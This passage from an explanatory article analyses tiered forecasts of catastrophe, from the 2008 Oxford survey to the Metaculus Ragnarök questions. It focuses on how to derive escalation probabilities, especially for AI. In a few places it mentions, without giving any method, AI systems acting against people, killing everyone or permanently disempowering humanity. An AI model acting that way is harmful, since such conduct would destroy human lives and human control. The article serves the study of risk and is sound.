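# Forecasts of AI and other catastrophes at several death tolls, from the 2008 Oxford survey to the Ragnarök questions on Metaculus

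## Probabilities at several death tolls and how to read them

A tiered severity forecast is a set of probabilities for the same risk at two or more levels of harm, such as one million dead, one billion dead and human extinction. Researchers and forecasting websites have gathered such sets since 2008 for nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other dangers. Their main use is to estimate the escalation probability, which is the chance that a disaster that has reached a lower level will go on to reach a higher one. An escalation probability is meaningful only if both levels are stated.

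Public estimates of AI risk usually come as one number rather than a probability for each of several death tolls. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) printed both figures a few lines apart, and a reader could easily rank them on one scale, but only Hubinger's specifies an outcome and a deadline. A disaster that killed one person in ten would presumably count as going "really, really badly" while leaving more than seven billion people alive. Similarly, two people who both say "10 percent" may mean very different outcomes, one a disaster with billions of survivors and the other extinction.

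Such single numbers are called "p(doom)", but people disagree about what doom covers. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. A commenter on the forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* compared quoting p(doom) to two party guests each announcing the average of some list of numbers. Both say "seven" and conclude that they agree, although their lists may have nothing in common. The term "existential risk" is ambiguous too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it to include futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential, so one person can consistently put p(doom) at 20 percent and existential risk at 90 to 98 percent, according to *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves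 surveys four broad ways of defining an existential catastrophe, only one of which is extinction.

Stating a death toll removes much of this ambiguity. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* proposed forecasting extinction, or a given drop in world population, instead of doom. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also distinguishes extinction from smaller death tolls. In his view, extinction may be vanishingly unlikely, but an incident that kills 1 percent or more of the population seems much more likely, because extinction would require killing people everywhere on earth. However, death tolls leave out a future in which people survive in good health but have permanently lost control of their affairs.

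### Nested thresholds

Two events are nested when one cannot happen without the other. Extinction, for example, is nested inside the event "at least a tenth of humanity dies". The probability can therefore only fall or stay level as the threshold rises. A forecaster who gives 3 percent to an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity and 5 percent to extinction through AI by the same date has made a mistake.

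How much the probability falls as the death toll rises depends on how the forecaster expects the disaster to unfold. A forecaster who thinks that any AI able to kill a tenth of humanity would also kill the rest will give nearly the same probability for both outcomes, while one who expects remote communities to survive almost anything will give a much lower probability for extinction.

The thresholds are easier to compare as heads. The figures below assume a world population of about 8.3 billion.

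| Threshold | Share of humanity lost | People left |
|---|---|---|
| One million dead | 0.012 percent | 8.3 billion |
| 1 percent dead | 1 percent | 8.2 billion |
| 10 percent dead (830 million) | 10 percent | 7.5 billion |
| One billion dead | 12 percent | 7.3 billion |
| Population down by 95 percent | 95 percent | 415 million |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | over 99.9999 percent | under 5,000 |
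| Extinction | 100 percent | none |

In this literature, "catastrophe" usually means the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, imagine a great-power war in the 2030s that kills 600 million people, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. Even that war would fall more than 200 million deaths short of the threshold.

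At the other end, a 95 percent fall in population would still leave more people than now live in the United States. How much worse extinction would be is partly a moral question. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* sets out one view, that extinction is bad mainly because everyone now alive would die. On that view, it is not much worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. People who also count the generations that would never be born will think the step from a 95 percent fall to extinction matters more than the fall itself.

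### The escalation formula

Write L for the lower event, for example a catastrophe, and H for the higher one, for example extinction. The multiplication rule of probability gives

P(L and H) = P(L) × P(H | L),

where P(H | L) is the probability of H given that L happens. If H cannot happen without L, then "L and H" is simply H. Dividing both sides by P(L) yields

P(H | L) = P(H) / P(L).

A forecaster who gives catastrophe an 8 percent chance and extinction a 2 percent chance implies, perhaps without noticing, that a catastrophe would have a one in four chance of ending in extinction.

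The division is valid only if both probabilities concern the same cause and the same period, and if every outcome that meets the higher death toll also meets the lower one. The causes can easily differ. For example, dividing the probability of extinction from any source by the probability of catastrophe from AI counts asteroids and pandemics only in the numerator. A pathogen designed with an AI system must also count under the same cause in both questions.

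If a catastrophe strikes in 2095 and the last survivors die in 2110, it counts as a catastrophe by 2100 but not as an extinction by 2100. Two forecasts with the same deadline therefore give the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction by that deadline, which is lower than the chance that it ever does.

Containment can fail as well. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the general case with a second term:

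P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C).

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI and E is an existential outcome. E includes permanent human disempowerment, which could happen gradually and without mass death, so the second term may be large. If E included only extinction, the second term would probably be small, but not necessarily zero, because a population could die out over centuries through low birth rates without 830 million people dying in any five-year period.

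Even a correct escalation probability is easy to misread as a measure of danger. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a safeguard may prevent mainly the catastrophes from which humanity would have recovered. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and the chance of extinction is 1 percent, the escalation probability is 10 percent. A safeguard that halves the chance of catastrophe by preventing only survivable catastrophes doubles the escalation probability to 20 percent, even though extinction is no more likely and the expected number of deaths falls.

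Forecasters can also answer the conditional question itself, as they do on the forecasting website Metaculus. An escalation probability is "asked directly" if forecasters gave it as their answer, and "implied" if a reader calculated it by division.

### Why published medians do not divide safely

The formula applies to one person's beliefs, but published figures mostly describe groups, usually by the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. For example, each person on a panel of three might give a probability of catastrophe and a probability of extinction from the same cause by the same date.

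| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Panellist B | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Panellist C | 40% | 4% | 10% |
| Median | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Mean | 17.3% | 3.0% | 20.3% |

The median of the three individual escalation probabilities is 10 percent, but a reader who sees only the two published medians will divide 4 by 10 and report 40 percent. That calculation divides C's extinction figure by B's catastrophe figure, and nobody on the panel believes the result. Dividing the medians can also produce an underestimate. If the extinction answers were 1, 0.5 and 16 percent, the ratio of medians would be 10 percent and the median individual ratio 40 percent.

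Dividing the means gives about 17 percent, which is the average of the three individual ratios, weighted by how likely each panellist thought a catastrophe was. C supplies 40 of the 52 points of catastrophe probability and so gets 77 percent of the weight, while A gets 4 percent. This weighting makes sense for a reader who began by trusting all three equally, because a catastrophe would be evidence that C had understood the world better than A. However, one very worried panellist can dominate the result.

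The ratio of medians is slightly informative if the same people answer both questions, because it must then fall between the lowest and highest individual ratios. On this panel that range is 1 to 50 percent, which is little help. If different people answer the two questions, the ratio has no such limit and can exceed 100 percent.

Some real forecasters give answers at least as awkward as A's. Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that 7 of 163 forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Their implied escalation probability is zero if they gave a catastrophe any chance, and undefined otherwise.

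Analysts still derive conditional probabilities from group figures. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from two groups to calculate the chance that a pandemic which kills 1 percent of humanity also kills 10 percent, assuming for simplicity that this chance stays constant over time. An economic model needs a number like this, but it reflects the group's summary figures and may not match any member's view.

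### Surveys, platforms and tournaments

In a one-off survey, researchers put the same questions once to a chosen group, such as the people at a conference. The 2008 Oxford survey, which asked about three death tolls, was of this kind. Surveys are cheap to run and can reach specialists who would never join a longer exercise. But respondents may give each question only a minute or two, usually gain nothing by being right, and rarely see one another's reasons. Those who reply may also be more or less worried than those who don't. A later survey tends to reach different people, so a change in the results can come from the sample alone.

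An open platform is a website where anyone can register, enter a probability and revise it until the question closes. Metaculus is the main example for these risks. It displays a community prediction, which aggregates its users' current forecasts, and for years it also computed a "Metaculus prediction" that gave more weight to users with better records. Because users can revise their forecasts, a platform can show how opinion changes from month to month, which a single survey cannot. But users choose which questions to answer, so the people forecasting extinction may differ from those forecasting catastrophe. This makes dividing one forecast by the other riskier than in a survey.

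A structured tournament has selected participants, a fixed schedule and rewards. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the 2022 tournament, in which forecasters began with their own estimates and then refined them in teams over four stages. They wrote out their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones. Participants spent far longer on each question than survey respondents do, but the group was small and the forecasts were not updated after the tournament closed.

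Tournaments of this kind rely heavily on superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed in a series of forecasting tournaments, gave that name to the top 2 percent of its forecasters, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* reports that the questions in those tournaments covered periods of a few weeks to several months. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on short-term questions on its ForecastBench leaderboard, which Dominus (2026) disputes in part in *The copier line*. Neither superforecasters nor AI models have a record on questions about the year 2100.

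### Why nobody can score the answers soon

Forecasters normally learn from a scoring rule. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.1 percent and another gives it 5 percent. Their scores can be computed only if humanity survives, in which case they are 0.000001 and 0.0025. Both are far better than the 0.25 of a person who answered 50 percent, although one of the two thought the risk was fifty times larger than the other did.

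In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a substitute for scoring forecasts against real outcomes. Organisers split forecasters with strong records into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast, which they can check within days. Forecasters could all win by giving the same lazy answer, such as zero. To prevent this, the researchers suggested making sure participants know that at least one of them will do the work properly, so that the others do best by working out what a careful person would conclude. In a randomised experiment on questions that did resolve, forecasters under this rule were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes.

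That evidence comes from short-term questions. Reciprocal scoring also rewards forecasters for predicting other people's opinions, so a good score shows accuracy about the world only if those opinions are accurate. The 2022 tournament, which used reciprocal scoring for its questions beyond 2030, offers a partial check. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-run risk, so the results give no reason yet to trust the worried participants more or less than the unworried ones. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

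An escalation probability is even harder to test, because the conditional question can be resolved only if a catastrophe happens. If none does, forecasts of 1 percent and 90 percent will both go unscored.

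## The 2008 Oxford survey and its three death tolls

In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, handed out an informal questionnaire at a conference. They asked how likely each of eight dangers was to kill at least a million people, at least a billion, and everyone before 2100. Their five-page *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) gives the median answers, which researchers were still citing a decade later.

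### The conference and the questions

The Global Catastrophic Risk Conference ran from 17 to 20 July. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković had just published a book of essays on the subject, and the conference brought together some of the book's contributors, according to *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008), a post by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Topics included asteroids, the 1918 influenza, nuclear terrorism, particle physics, insurance and social collapse. On the last morning, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence spoke about AI. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix then spoke about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of trillions of tiny machines to make almost any product, including weapons.

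*Reason* magazine's dispatch from the conference, *The End of Humanity*, reports that the nuclear specialists acknowledged neither nuclear war nor nuclear terrorism would cause human extinction, while the speakers on AI and nanotechnology described dangers that could.

The Future of Humanity Institute also took registrations through its website, so some of the audience presumably came out of interest. Sandberg and Bostrom describe the respondents only as participants, so they might have been virologists, philosophers or journalists. Few are likely to have known much about more than one or two of the eight dangers.

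Participants wrote their best guess for each danger at each death toll, plus one figure for extinction from any cause. They could also add other dangers, and several added climate disasters, resource shortages or a totalitarian world government. Asteroids and comets had taken up most of a morning at the conference, but they were not on the list and came up only because respondents suggested them.

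### The medians and their ratios

The table gives all the medians, in the order of the extinction column. The last two columns are the implied escalation probabilities.

| Danger, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | From 1 million to 1 billion | From 1 billion to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 40% | 50% |
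| Superintelligent AI (total killed) | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| All wars, including civil wars (total killed) | 98% | 30% | 4% | 31% | 13% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 33% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars (total killed) | 30% | 10% | 1% | 33% | 10% |
| Single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 20% | 50% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 8% | 1% |
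| All acts of nuclear terrorism (total killed) | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 7% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% | | |

The ranking depends heavily on the death toll. Superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) ranks seventh of the eight risks at a million deaths, well behind nuclear terrorism, but ties for first at extinction. The median estimate for extinction through AI is half the estimate for a million deaths from AI and the same as the estimate for a billion.

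The median estimate of the chance of killing a billion people was 10 percent for nanotech weapons, engineered pandemics and nuclear wars alike, but the medians for extinction were 5, 2 and 1 percent respectively. The lower figure for nuclear war fits what participants heard at the conference. According to Reason, Joseph Cirincione of the Ploughshares Fund, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, put the immediate deaths from a full exchange between the United States and Russia at 133 to 286 million. A billion deaths would therefore require a further cause, most likely famine after smoke had cooled the climate, and the famine would have to reach everyone to cause extinction.

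The implied chance that a catastrophe killing a billion people would go on to cause extinction is lowest for natural pandemics, at 1 percent, and nuclear terrorism, at 3 percent. It is highest for AI and nanotechnology, neither of which could yet kill on that scale in 2008. This may be sound, because a disease spreads without aim and usually leaves survivors, while a machine or an army with nanotech weapons could hunt them down. It may also reflect ignorance, since people have centuries of evidence about how epidemics end but none about superintelligence that would lower their estimate of extinction.

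The overall figure of 19 percent is close to the sum of the eight extinction medians, which is 17.6 percent. This is weak evidence of consistency, since medians need not add up and some of the dangers overlap. If respondents were adding up the risks, they allowed a small extra probability for dangers missing from the list. In his blog post about the conference, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), Sandberg lists "other bangs", extinction events that nobody has thought of yet, among the top concerns there, alongside bioweapons, nanoweapons and superintelligence.

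### Why the AI figures tie

The tie could mean that respondents saw superintelligence as all or nothing, as some people in Oxford did. Yudkowsky told the audience that an unfriendly AI would kill everyone, with no final battle and nowhere to hide, and that humanity would get only one chance to build a friendly one. The medians only partly fit this view, because the median for a million deaths is twice the other two.

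Rounding is a simpler explanation. Someone who puts the chance of a billion deaths at 6 percent and the chance of extinction at 4 percent might well write 5 for both.

Medians can also tie when very few respondents give tied answers. If every respondent had given both estimates and rated extinction less likely than a billion deaths, the median for extinction would have been lower too, because reducing every number in a list reduces the median. With complete answers, a tie would therefore show only that at least one respondent rated extinction at least as likely as a billion deaths.

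Sandberg and Bostrom left blank answers out of the medians, which removes even that guarantee. Suppose five people had answered the AI question like this:

| | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction given 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 1% | blank | unknown |
| Respondent 2 | 2% | blank | unknown |
| Respondent 3 | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| Respondent 4 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Respondent 5 | 20% | 8% | 40% |
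| Median of the answers given | 5% | 5% | 40% |

The two medians are equal, although none of the three people who answered both questions puts the escalation probability above 50 percent. If the first two people left the extinction box blank because they thought extinction impossible, counting their blanks as zeros would lower the extinction median to 2 percent and the ratio of medians to 40 percent. Sandberg and Bostrom say that some blanks may have meant zero.

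An appendix shows the individual answers as grey dots and the median as a bar. The dots show how widely opinions spread at each death toll, but because they are all one colour, a reader can't tell which answers came from the same person. Calculating individual escalation probabilities requires that information.

The wording of the AI question probably raised the ratio as well, because it covered only deaths caused by superintelligent AI. If a terrorist used a much weaker system to design a pathogen, the victims would not count, and disasters of that kind seem the most likely to stop short of extinction. Each AI figure also takes into account the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence before 2100. A respondent who thought that chance was 50 percent and answered 5 percent for extinction was implying a 10 percent chance of extinction if someone did build one.

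### Weaknesses in the design

Sandberg and Bostrom asked about total deaths from AI, wars, nuclear wars and nuclear terrorism, but about deaths in the single biggest event for pandemics and nanotech accidents. For nanotech weapons they specified neither. If one war killed 600 million people in 2040 and another killed 600 million in 2080, the total would pass a billion although neither war had killed that many. The 13 percent for wars is therefore lower than the chance that a war which has killed a billion people goes on to kill everyone, because the billion-death figure includes futures in which several smaller wars add up to a billion deaths. The pandemic questions don't have this problem, so we can't safely conclude from the table that engineered pandemics are more likely to escalate than wars.

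Some of the dangers also include others. Wars include nuclear wars and most fighting with nanotech weapons, yet the median estimate of the chance of extinction is 5 percent for nanotech weapons and only 4 percent for all wars. One person could give both estimates if they expected terrorists or a lone fanatic to use the weapons outside any war. More likely, respondents were thinking of familiar weapons when they answered the question about wars.

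The report does not give the number of respondents. One person's change of mind could have moved a median noticeably if there were ten, but hardly at all if there were a hundred. The number may also differ from cell to cell, since people could skip questions. If some people left a question blank to mean zero, the medians would be too high, probably most of all in the extinction column, where zero is the most tempting answer. That would make the escalation probabilities in the last column of the table too high.

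People who thought these dangers negligible would have had little reason to spend four days hearing about them, so the sample probably over-represented worried people. The effect on the escalation probabilities is harder to guess, because the ratios may barely change if worried people give higher figures at every death toll.

Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give a broad possibility a higher total probability when it is split into named parts, and the availability heuristic, judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. An audience that had just heard a talk about killer machines or plague would be prone to the second. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, posted four days after the conference ended, Sandberg warned that asking people for likelihoods invites them to bring in politics and to confuse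 probability with concern.

Many of the participants stayed for a workshop on 21 July about what governments should do about catastrophic risks. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) lists its recommendations, which include assessing these risks with prediction markets, peer review and the Delphi method. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer in rounds and see an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons before they revise their figures. The survey questionnaire had a single round and did not ask for reasons.

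Two of the million-death questions now have answers, or nearly so. Wars since 2008 have together killed more than a million people, which the median forecast had put at 98 percent likely. COVID-19 has killed several million, which settles the question about natural pandemics (median 60 percent) unless the virus came from a laboratory, which is still disputed. Neither outcome tests the forecasts for higher death tolls.

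### Later uses and assessments

The most substantial later use of the survey was in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), which examined whether preventing human extinction from disease is good value for money. They estimated the probability of extinction in three ways, the first of which was to adopt the 2008 medians of 2 percent for an engineered pandemic and 0.05 percent for a natural one. They said that the survey directly measured the quantity they wanted, but that the answers were probably subjective and unreliable, nobody had corrected for response bias, and the respondents had no training in giving calibrated probabilities.

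Their other two approaches gave far lower results, the highest being an estimate for bioterrorism of 1.4 in a million a year. A 2 percent risk spread evenly over the 92 years to 2100 is about 2 in 10,000 a year, roughly 150 times as high.

The three death tolls help show where the survey and Millett and Snyder-Beattie disagree. In their second approach, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the chance that research on dangerous viruses starts a global pandemic, by accident or through misuse, at between 0.016 and 0.8 percent a year, or between 1.5 and 52 percent over 92 years. The survey's 30 percent for an engineered pandemic with at least a million dead is well within this range. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, while the survey medians imply that one in 15 engineered pandemics that kill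 at least a million people would end in extinction. This difference accounts for almost the whole gap, and neither side has much evidence for its figure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call theirs "somewhat arbitrary" and deliberately conservative.

Their conclusion holds without the survey. Even with their lowest estimates, they find that reducing extinction risk can do more good per dollar than ordinary biosecurity work, if future generations count.

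*Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) also lists the survey's 5 percent figure for AI in a catalogue of published estimates, and the organisers of the 2022 tournament later showed it to their participants. Rowe and Beard complain that such surveys do little to ensure that suitable experts take part or that they know about common errors of judgment. They suggest treating the numbers as a rough guide to which risks differ by orders of magnitude. By that standard, the extinction column supports ranking AI above natural pandemics, where the gap is a hundredfold, but not above wars, where it is 5 percent against 4 percent.

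Tonn and Stiefel (2013) judged in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* that none of the existing estimates of human extinction rested on a rigorous method. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* and found that researchers often repeat badly made estimates when better ones exist. The 2008 survey accounts for five entries in their literature review, so anyone counting entries would mistake one survey's guesses for several independent findings.

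Beard and colleagues rate opinion surveys in general as medium for rigour and low for both handling uncertainty and usefulness. Averaging many opinions can cancel out individual errors, but only if people judge independently, and respondents at a conference have heard the same talks and one another's views. Beard and colleagues would prefer structured methods such as Delphi.

In his reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) separates the chance of an initial event from the escalation probability, here the chance that the event's harm reaches civilisational collapse or worse. The two need different kinds of study, because escalation depends on how well the survivors cope. Nuclear strategists who know a lot about how a war would start may know very little about farming under a darkened sky. The Oxford questionnaire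 had no separate question about escalation, so respondents had to combine both probabilities in one guess.

Baum also found that easier methods tend to give worse results. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept this trade-off but argue that the field could easily do better on both counts. The 2008 survey supports their argument. Without making the questionnaire much harder to run, Sandberg and Bostrom could have reported the number of respondents and how many boxes people left blank, and asked directly how likely a disaster that killed a billion people would be to end in extinction.

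## The Ragnarök questions on Metaculus

In October 2018 Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, began a series of linked Metaculus questions about disasters that could kill much of humanity. The series is named after the battle at the end of the world in Norse myth. Besiroglu asked forecasters directly how likely a catastrophe was to escalate to a higher death toll, which Sandberg and Bostrom had left readers to work out by division. Besiroglu combined the answers into a table in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Besiroglu, 2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and later updated the table twice. In the latest version, from September 2023, AI has a 6.16 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3.39 percent chance of causing near extinction. These figures imply that an AI catastrophe would have about a 55 percent chance of leading to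 near extinction.

### The wording of the questions

The estimate for AI is based on three questions. The dates come from Besiroglu's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) and from two pages of Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) and its 2019 continuation.

| Question | Opened | Closes | Scheduled resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline question: will the population fall by at least 10 percent in any five years before 2100? | 11 October 2018 | 1 January 2100 | 2 January 2100 |
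| Cause question: if a global catastrophe occurs, will an AI "failure-mode" be the cause? | 13 October 2018 | 1 January 2100 | 31 January 2100 |
| 95 percent question: if an AI catastrophe occurs, will it reduce the population by 95 percent or more? | 13 January 2019 | 31 December 2099 | 15 June 2101 |

The main question is about a net fall in population, so births offset some of the deaths. The world's population now grows by about 70 million a year. A disaster that killed 830 million people in a month would meet the threshold, but the same number of deaths spread over five years would not, because ordinary growth would offset about 350 million of them.

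To count as near extinction, the population must fall by at least 10 percent within five years and by at least 95 percent within 25 years. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity in 2095 can therefore count even if the population doesn't fall by 95 percent until 2120. Besiroglu's column heading, "Chance of (near) extinction by 2100", is slightly misleading, since only the initial catastrophe has to happen by 2100. The 25-year limit avoids most of the undercounting that a single deadline causes.

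Metaculus lists inconsistent resolution dates for some of the questions. The 95 percent question for "other risks" resolves on 31 December 2124, which leaves 25 years after the last possible catastrophe. The AI version resolves in June 2101. If an AI catastrophe began after mid-2076, its 25 years would not be over by then, so Metaculus would presumably have to postpone the resolution.

Deciding what counts as an AI catastrophe is harder. In a companion question about when such a catastrophe would happen, Besiroglu requires it to be "principally due to the deployment of AI system(s)", so other causes can contribute as long as AI is the main one. But if a faulty AI early-warning system reported a missile attack that wasn't happening, and a president launched nuclear weapons in response, reasonable people would disagree about whether the AI or the weapons were the principal cause of the deaths.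 A terrorist could also get an AI model to design a pathogen. The model would have done what its user wanted, so "failure-mode" would be a poor description, and the disaster would fit just as well under Besiroglu's separate question on biotechnology and bioengineered organisms. Somebody at Metaculus would have to settle these cases one at a time.

As with the 2008 question about superintelligent AI, the narrow category probably raises the escalation probability. If forecasters count AI-designed pathogens as biological catastrophes and AI-triggered wars as nuclear ones, the AI category mainly covers disasters in which an AI system itself acts against people.

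If no AI catastrophe occurs, Besiroglu's question on timing resolves as "ambiguous", which on Metaculus means that nobody receives a score.

### Multiplying the answers

Besiroglu calculated the probability of an AI catastrophe, and then of near extinction through AI, by multiplying along the chain. Write C for any catastrophe before 2100, A for an AI catastrophe and N for near extinction through AI. Then

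P(A) = P(C) × P(A | C)

P(N) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(N | A).

In early 2021 the community predictions for the three questions were 24, 22 and 51 percent.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe before 2100 | taken from the headline question | 24% |
| AI catastrophe | 24% × 22% | 5.3% |
| Near extinction through AI | 5.3% × 51% | 2.7% |

The results page for Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* shows the same two multiplications for each cause, using 1,820 predictions as of 10 February 2021.

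Dividing 2.7 by 5.3 gives 51 percent, which is the forecasters' answer to the 95 percent question. The same holds for every pair of figures in Besiroglu's tables, apart from rounding, because the division only undoes a multiplication. Dividing the 2008 medians, by contrast, could produce a number that no respondent believed. The escalation probability is the most direct figure in the Metaculus series, while the probabilities of AI catastrophe and near extinction are derived.

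Besiroglu's tables use the Metaculus prediction rather than the community prediction. A user called alexrjl explained under Besiroglu's post that the Metaculus prediction weights users by their records, typically over many hundreds of resolved forecasts, and also corrects for calibration. Most visitors could not see it on open questions. According to christianM, a commenter who worked with Metaculus, users had to reach a certain level on the site and then spend "tachyons", its internal currency, to unlock the prediction for a question.

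The choice between the Metaculus and community predictions affects the probability of an AI catastrophe more than the probability that such a catastrophe escalates to near extinction. In February 2021 the community predictions implied a 5.3 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and a 2.7 percent chance of near extinction. The Metaculus predictions, which give more weight to the better forecasters, implied 3.99 and 1.88 percent. The probability of catastrophe was therefore about a quarter lower, while the probability of escalation fell only from 51 to 47 percent.

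### The tables of 2021, 2022 and 2023

The February 2021 figures below come from the original version of Besiroglu's post, and the others come from the two updates. Each cell lists the probability of catastrophe, then the probability of near extinction, both in percent.

| Cause | February 2021 | June 2022 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.99 / 1.88 | 3.06 / 1.56 | 6.16 / 3.39 |
| Nuclear war | 4.18 / 0.29 | 1.87 / 0.06 | 2.86 / 0.06 |
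| Biotechnology or engineered pathogens | 4.18 / 0.17 | 2.21 / 0.07 | 1.52 / 0.07 |
| Other risks | not listed | 1.36 / 0.11 | 1.52 / 0.13 |
| Natural pandemics | not listed | 0.51 / not given | 0.62 / not given |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 1.71 / 0.02 | 0.51 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.57 / not given | 0.17 / 0.06 | 0.02 / 0.01 |

Both AI figures fell by roughly a fifth between the first two tables and then more than doubled. Between June 2022 and September 2023, the probability of near extinction grew by a factor of 2.17, almost entirely because the probability of catastrophe grew by a factor of 2.01. The probability that a catastrophe would escalate to near extinction rose only from 51 to 55 percent.

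The text around the 2023 table is partly out of date, because Besiroglu replaced the numbers in the table without revising every sentence about them. The post still gives a total of about 17 percent for catastrophe and 1.9 percent for near extinction. These totals assume that the risks are independent, so each should equal 100 percent minus the product of the chances of escaping each risk. For the 2023 table, this gives 12.2 percent for catastrophe and 3.7 percent for near extinction. The 1.9 percent figure matches the June 2022 table, but the 17 percent figure matches none of the three tables and may be left over from an update in between.

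Besiroglu also writes that nuclear war and engineered pathogens are the most likely causes of a major catastrophe. That was true in February 2021, but AI leads in both later tables. The post gives AI at least five times the chance of causing near extinction as all the other risks combined, which fits June 2022, but by September 2023 the ratio was above twelve.

Hadshar lists the results of the 2022 tournament alongside outdated Metaculus figures for AI. The figures, 3.99 and 1.9 percent, date from February 2021, and Besiroglu had lowered them to 3.06 and 1.56 percent before the tournament ended. Hadshar also puts the 1.9 percent in a row for extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, and notes only in a footnote that the Metaculus figure is for a 95 percent fall in population.

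### Escalation for other causes

Dividing the figures in each cell gives the probability that a catastrophe escalates to near extinction. Only four causes have figures large enough for this to be useful.

| Cause | February 2021 | June 2022 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 47% | 51% | 55% |
| Other risks | not listed | 8% | 9% |
| Biotechnology or engineered pathogens | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Nuclear war | 7% | 3% | 2% |

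In the September 2023 forecasts, a nuclear catastrophe was nearly half as likely as an AI catastrophe, but AI was more than fifty times as likely as a nuclear catastrophe to cause near extinction. When the probabilities for each cause are added up, AI accounts for about half of the total for catastrophe and 93 percent of the total for near extinction.

Nanotechnology's escalation probability in 2023 comes out at 50 percent, close to AI's, but this is 0.01 divided by 0.02, and both numbers are rounded. The true ratio could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent. For climate change, the calculation is zero divided by zero, which gives no ratio. The climate figure is also odd because it fell from 0.51 percent to less than 0.005 percent in fifteen months, and forecasters are unlikely to have ruled out a climate catastrophe in that time.

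The correction for calibration is a more likely explanation, because it can push a small probability close to zero. According to Besiroglu's question page, ordinary users in autumn 2024 still gave climate change or geoengineering a 5 percent chance of being the cause if a catastrophe occurred.

The community predictions for escalation avoid the rounding problem, because forecasters enter them directly. In autumn 2024 they were 1 percent for a climate disaster and 5 percent for a nuclear one. At about the same time, Besiroglu's page on AI as a cause shows 8 percent for a biological catastrophe, and the page on AI escalation shows 22 percent for "other risks". All are close to or above the 2023 ratios and far below the figure for AI, which was then above 60 percent. The climate figure is the median of 188 answers, but their mean was 6.6 percent, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

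The background to the question on biological catastrophes in *Ragnarök Question Series* (Besiroglu, 2019) quotes the 2008 Oxford medians for extinction through pandemics. It also includes an extrapolation from historical data, which puts the chance of an attack that kills more than five billion people by 2100 at roughly 0.01 percent. The Metaculus prediction of 0.07 percent for near extinction is much closer to that estimate than to the Oxford median of 2 percent for an engineered pandemic. Still, the Metaculus forecasters could read the Oxford results, so the two sources may not be independent evidence about pathogens.

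### Causes that overlap

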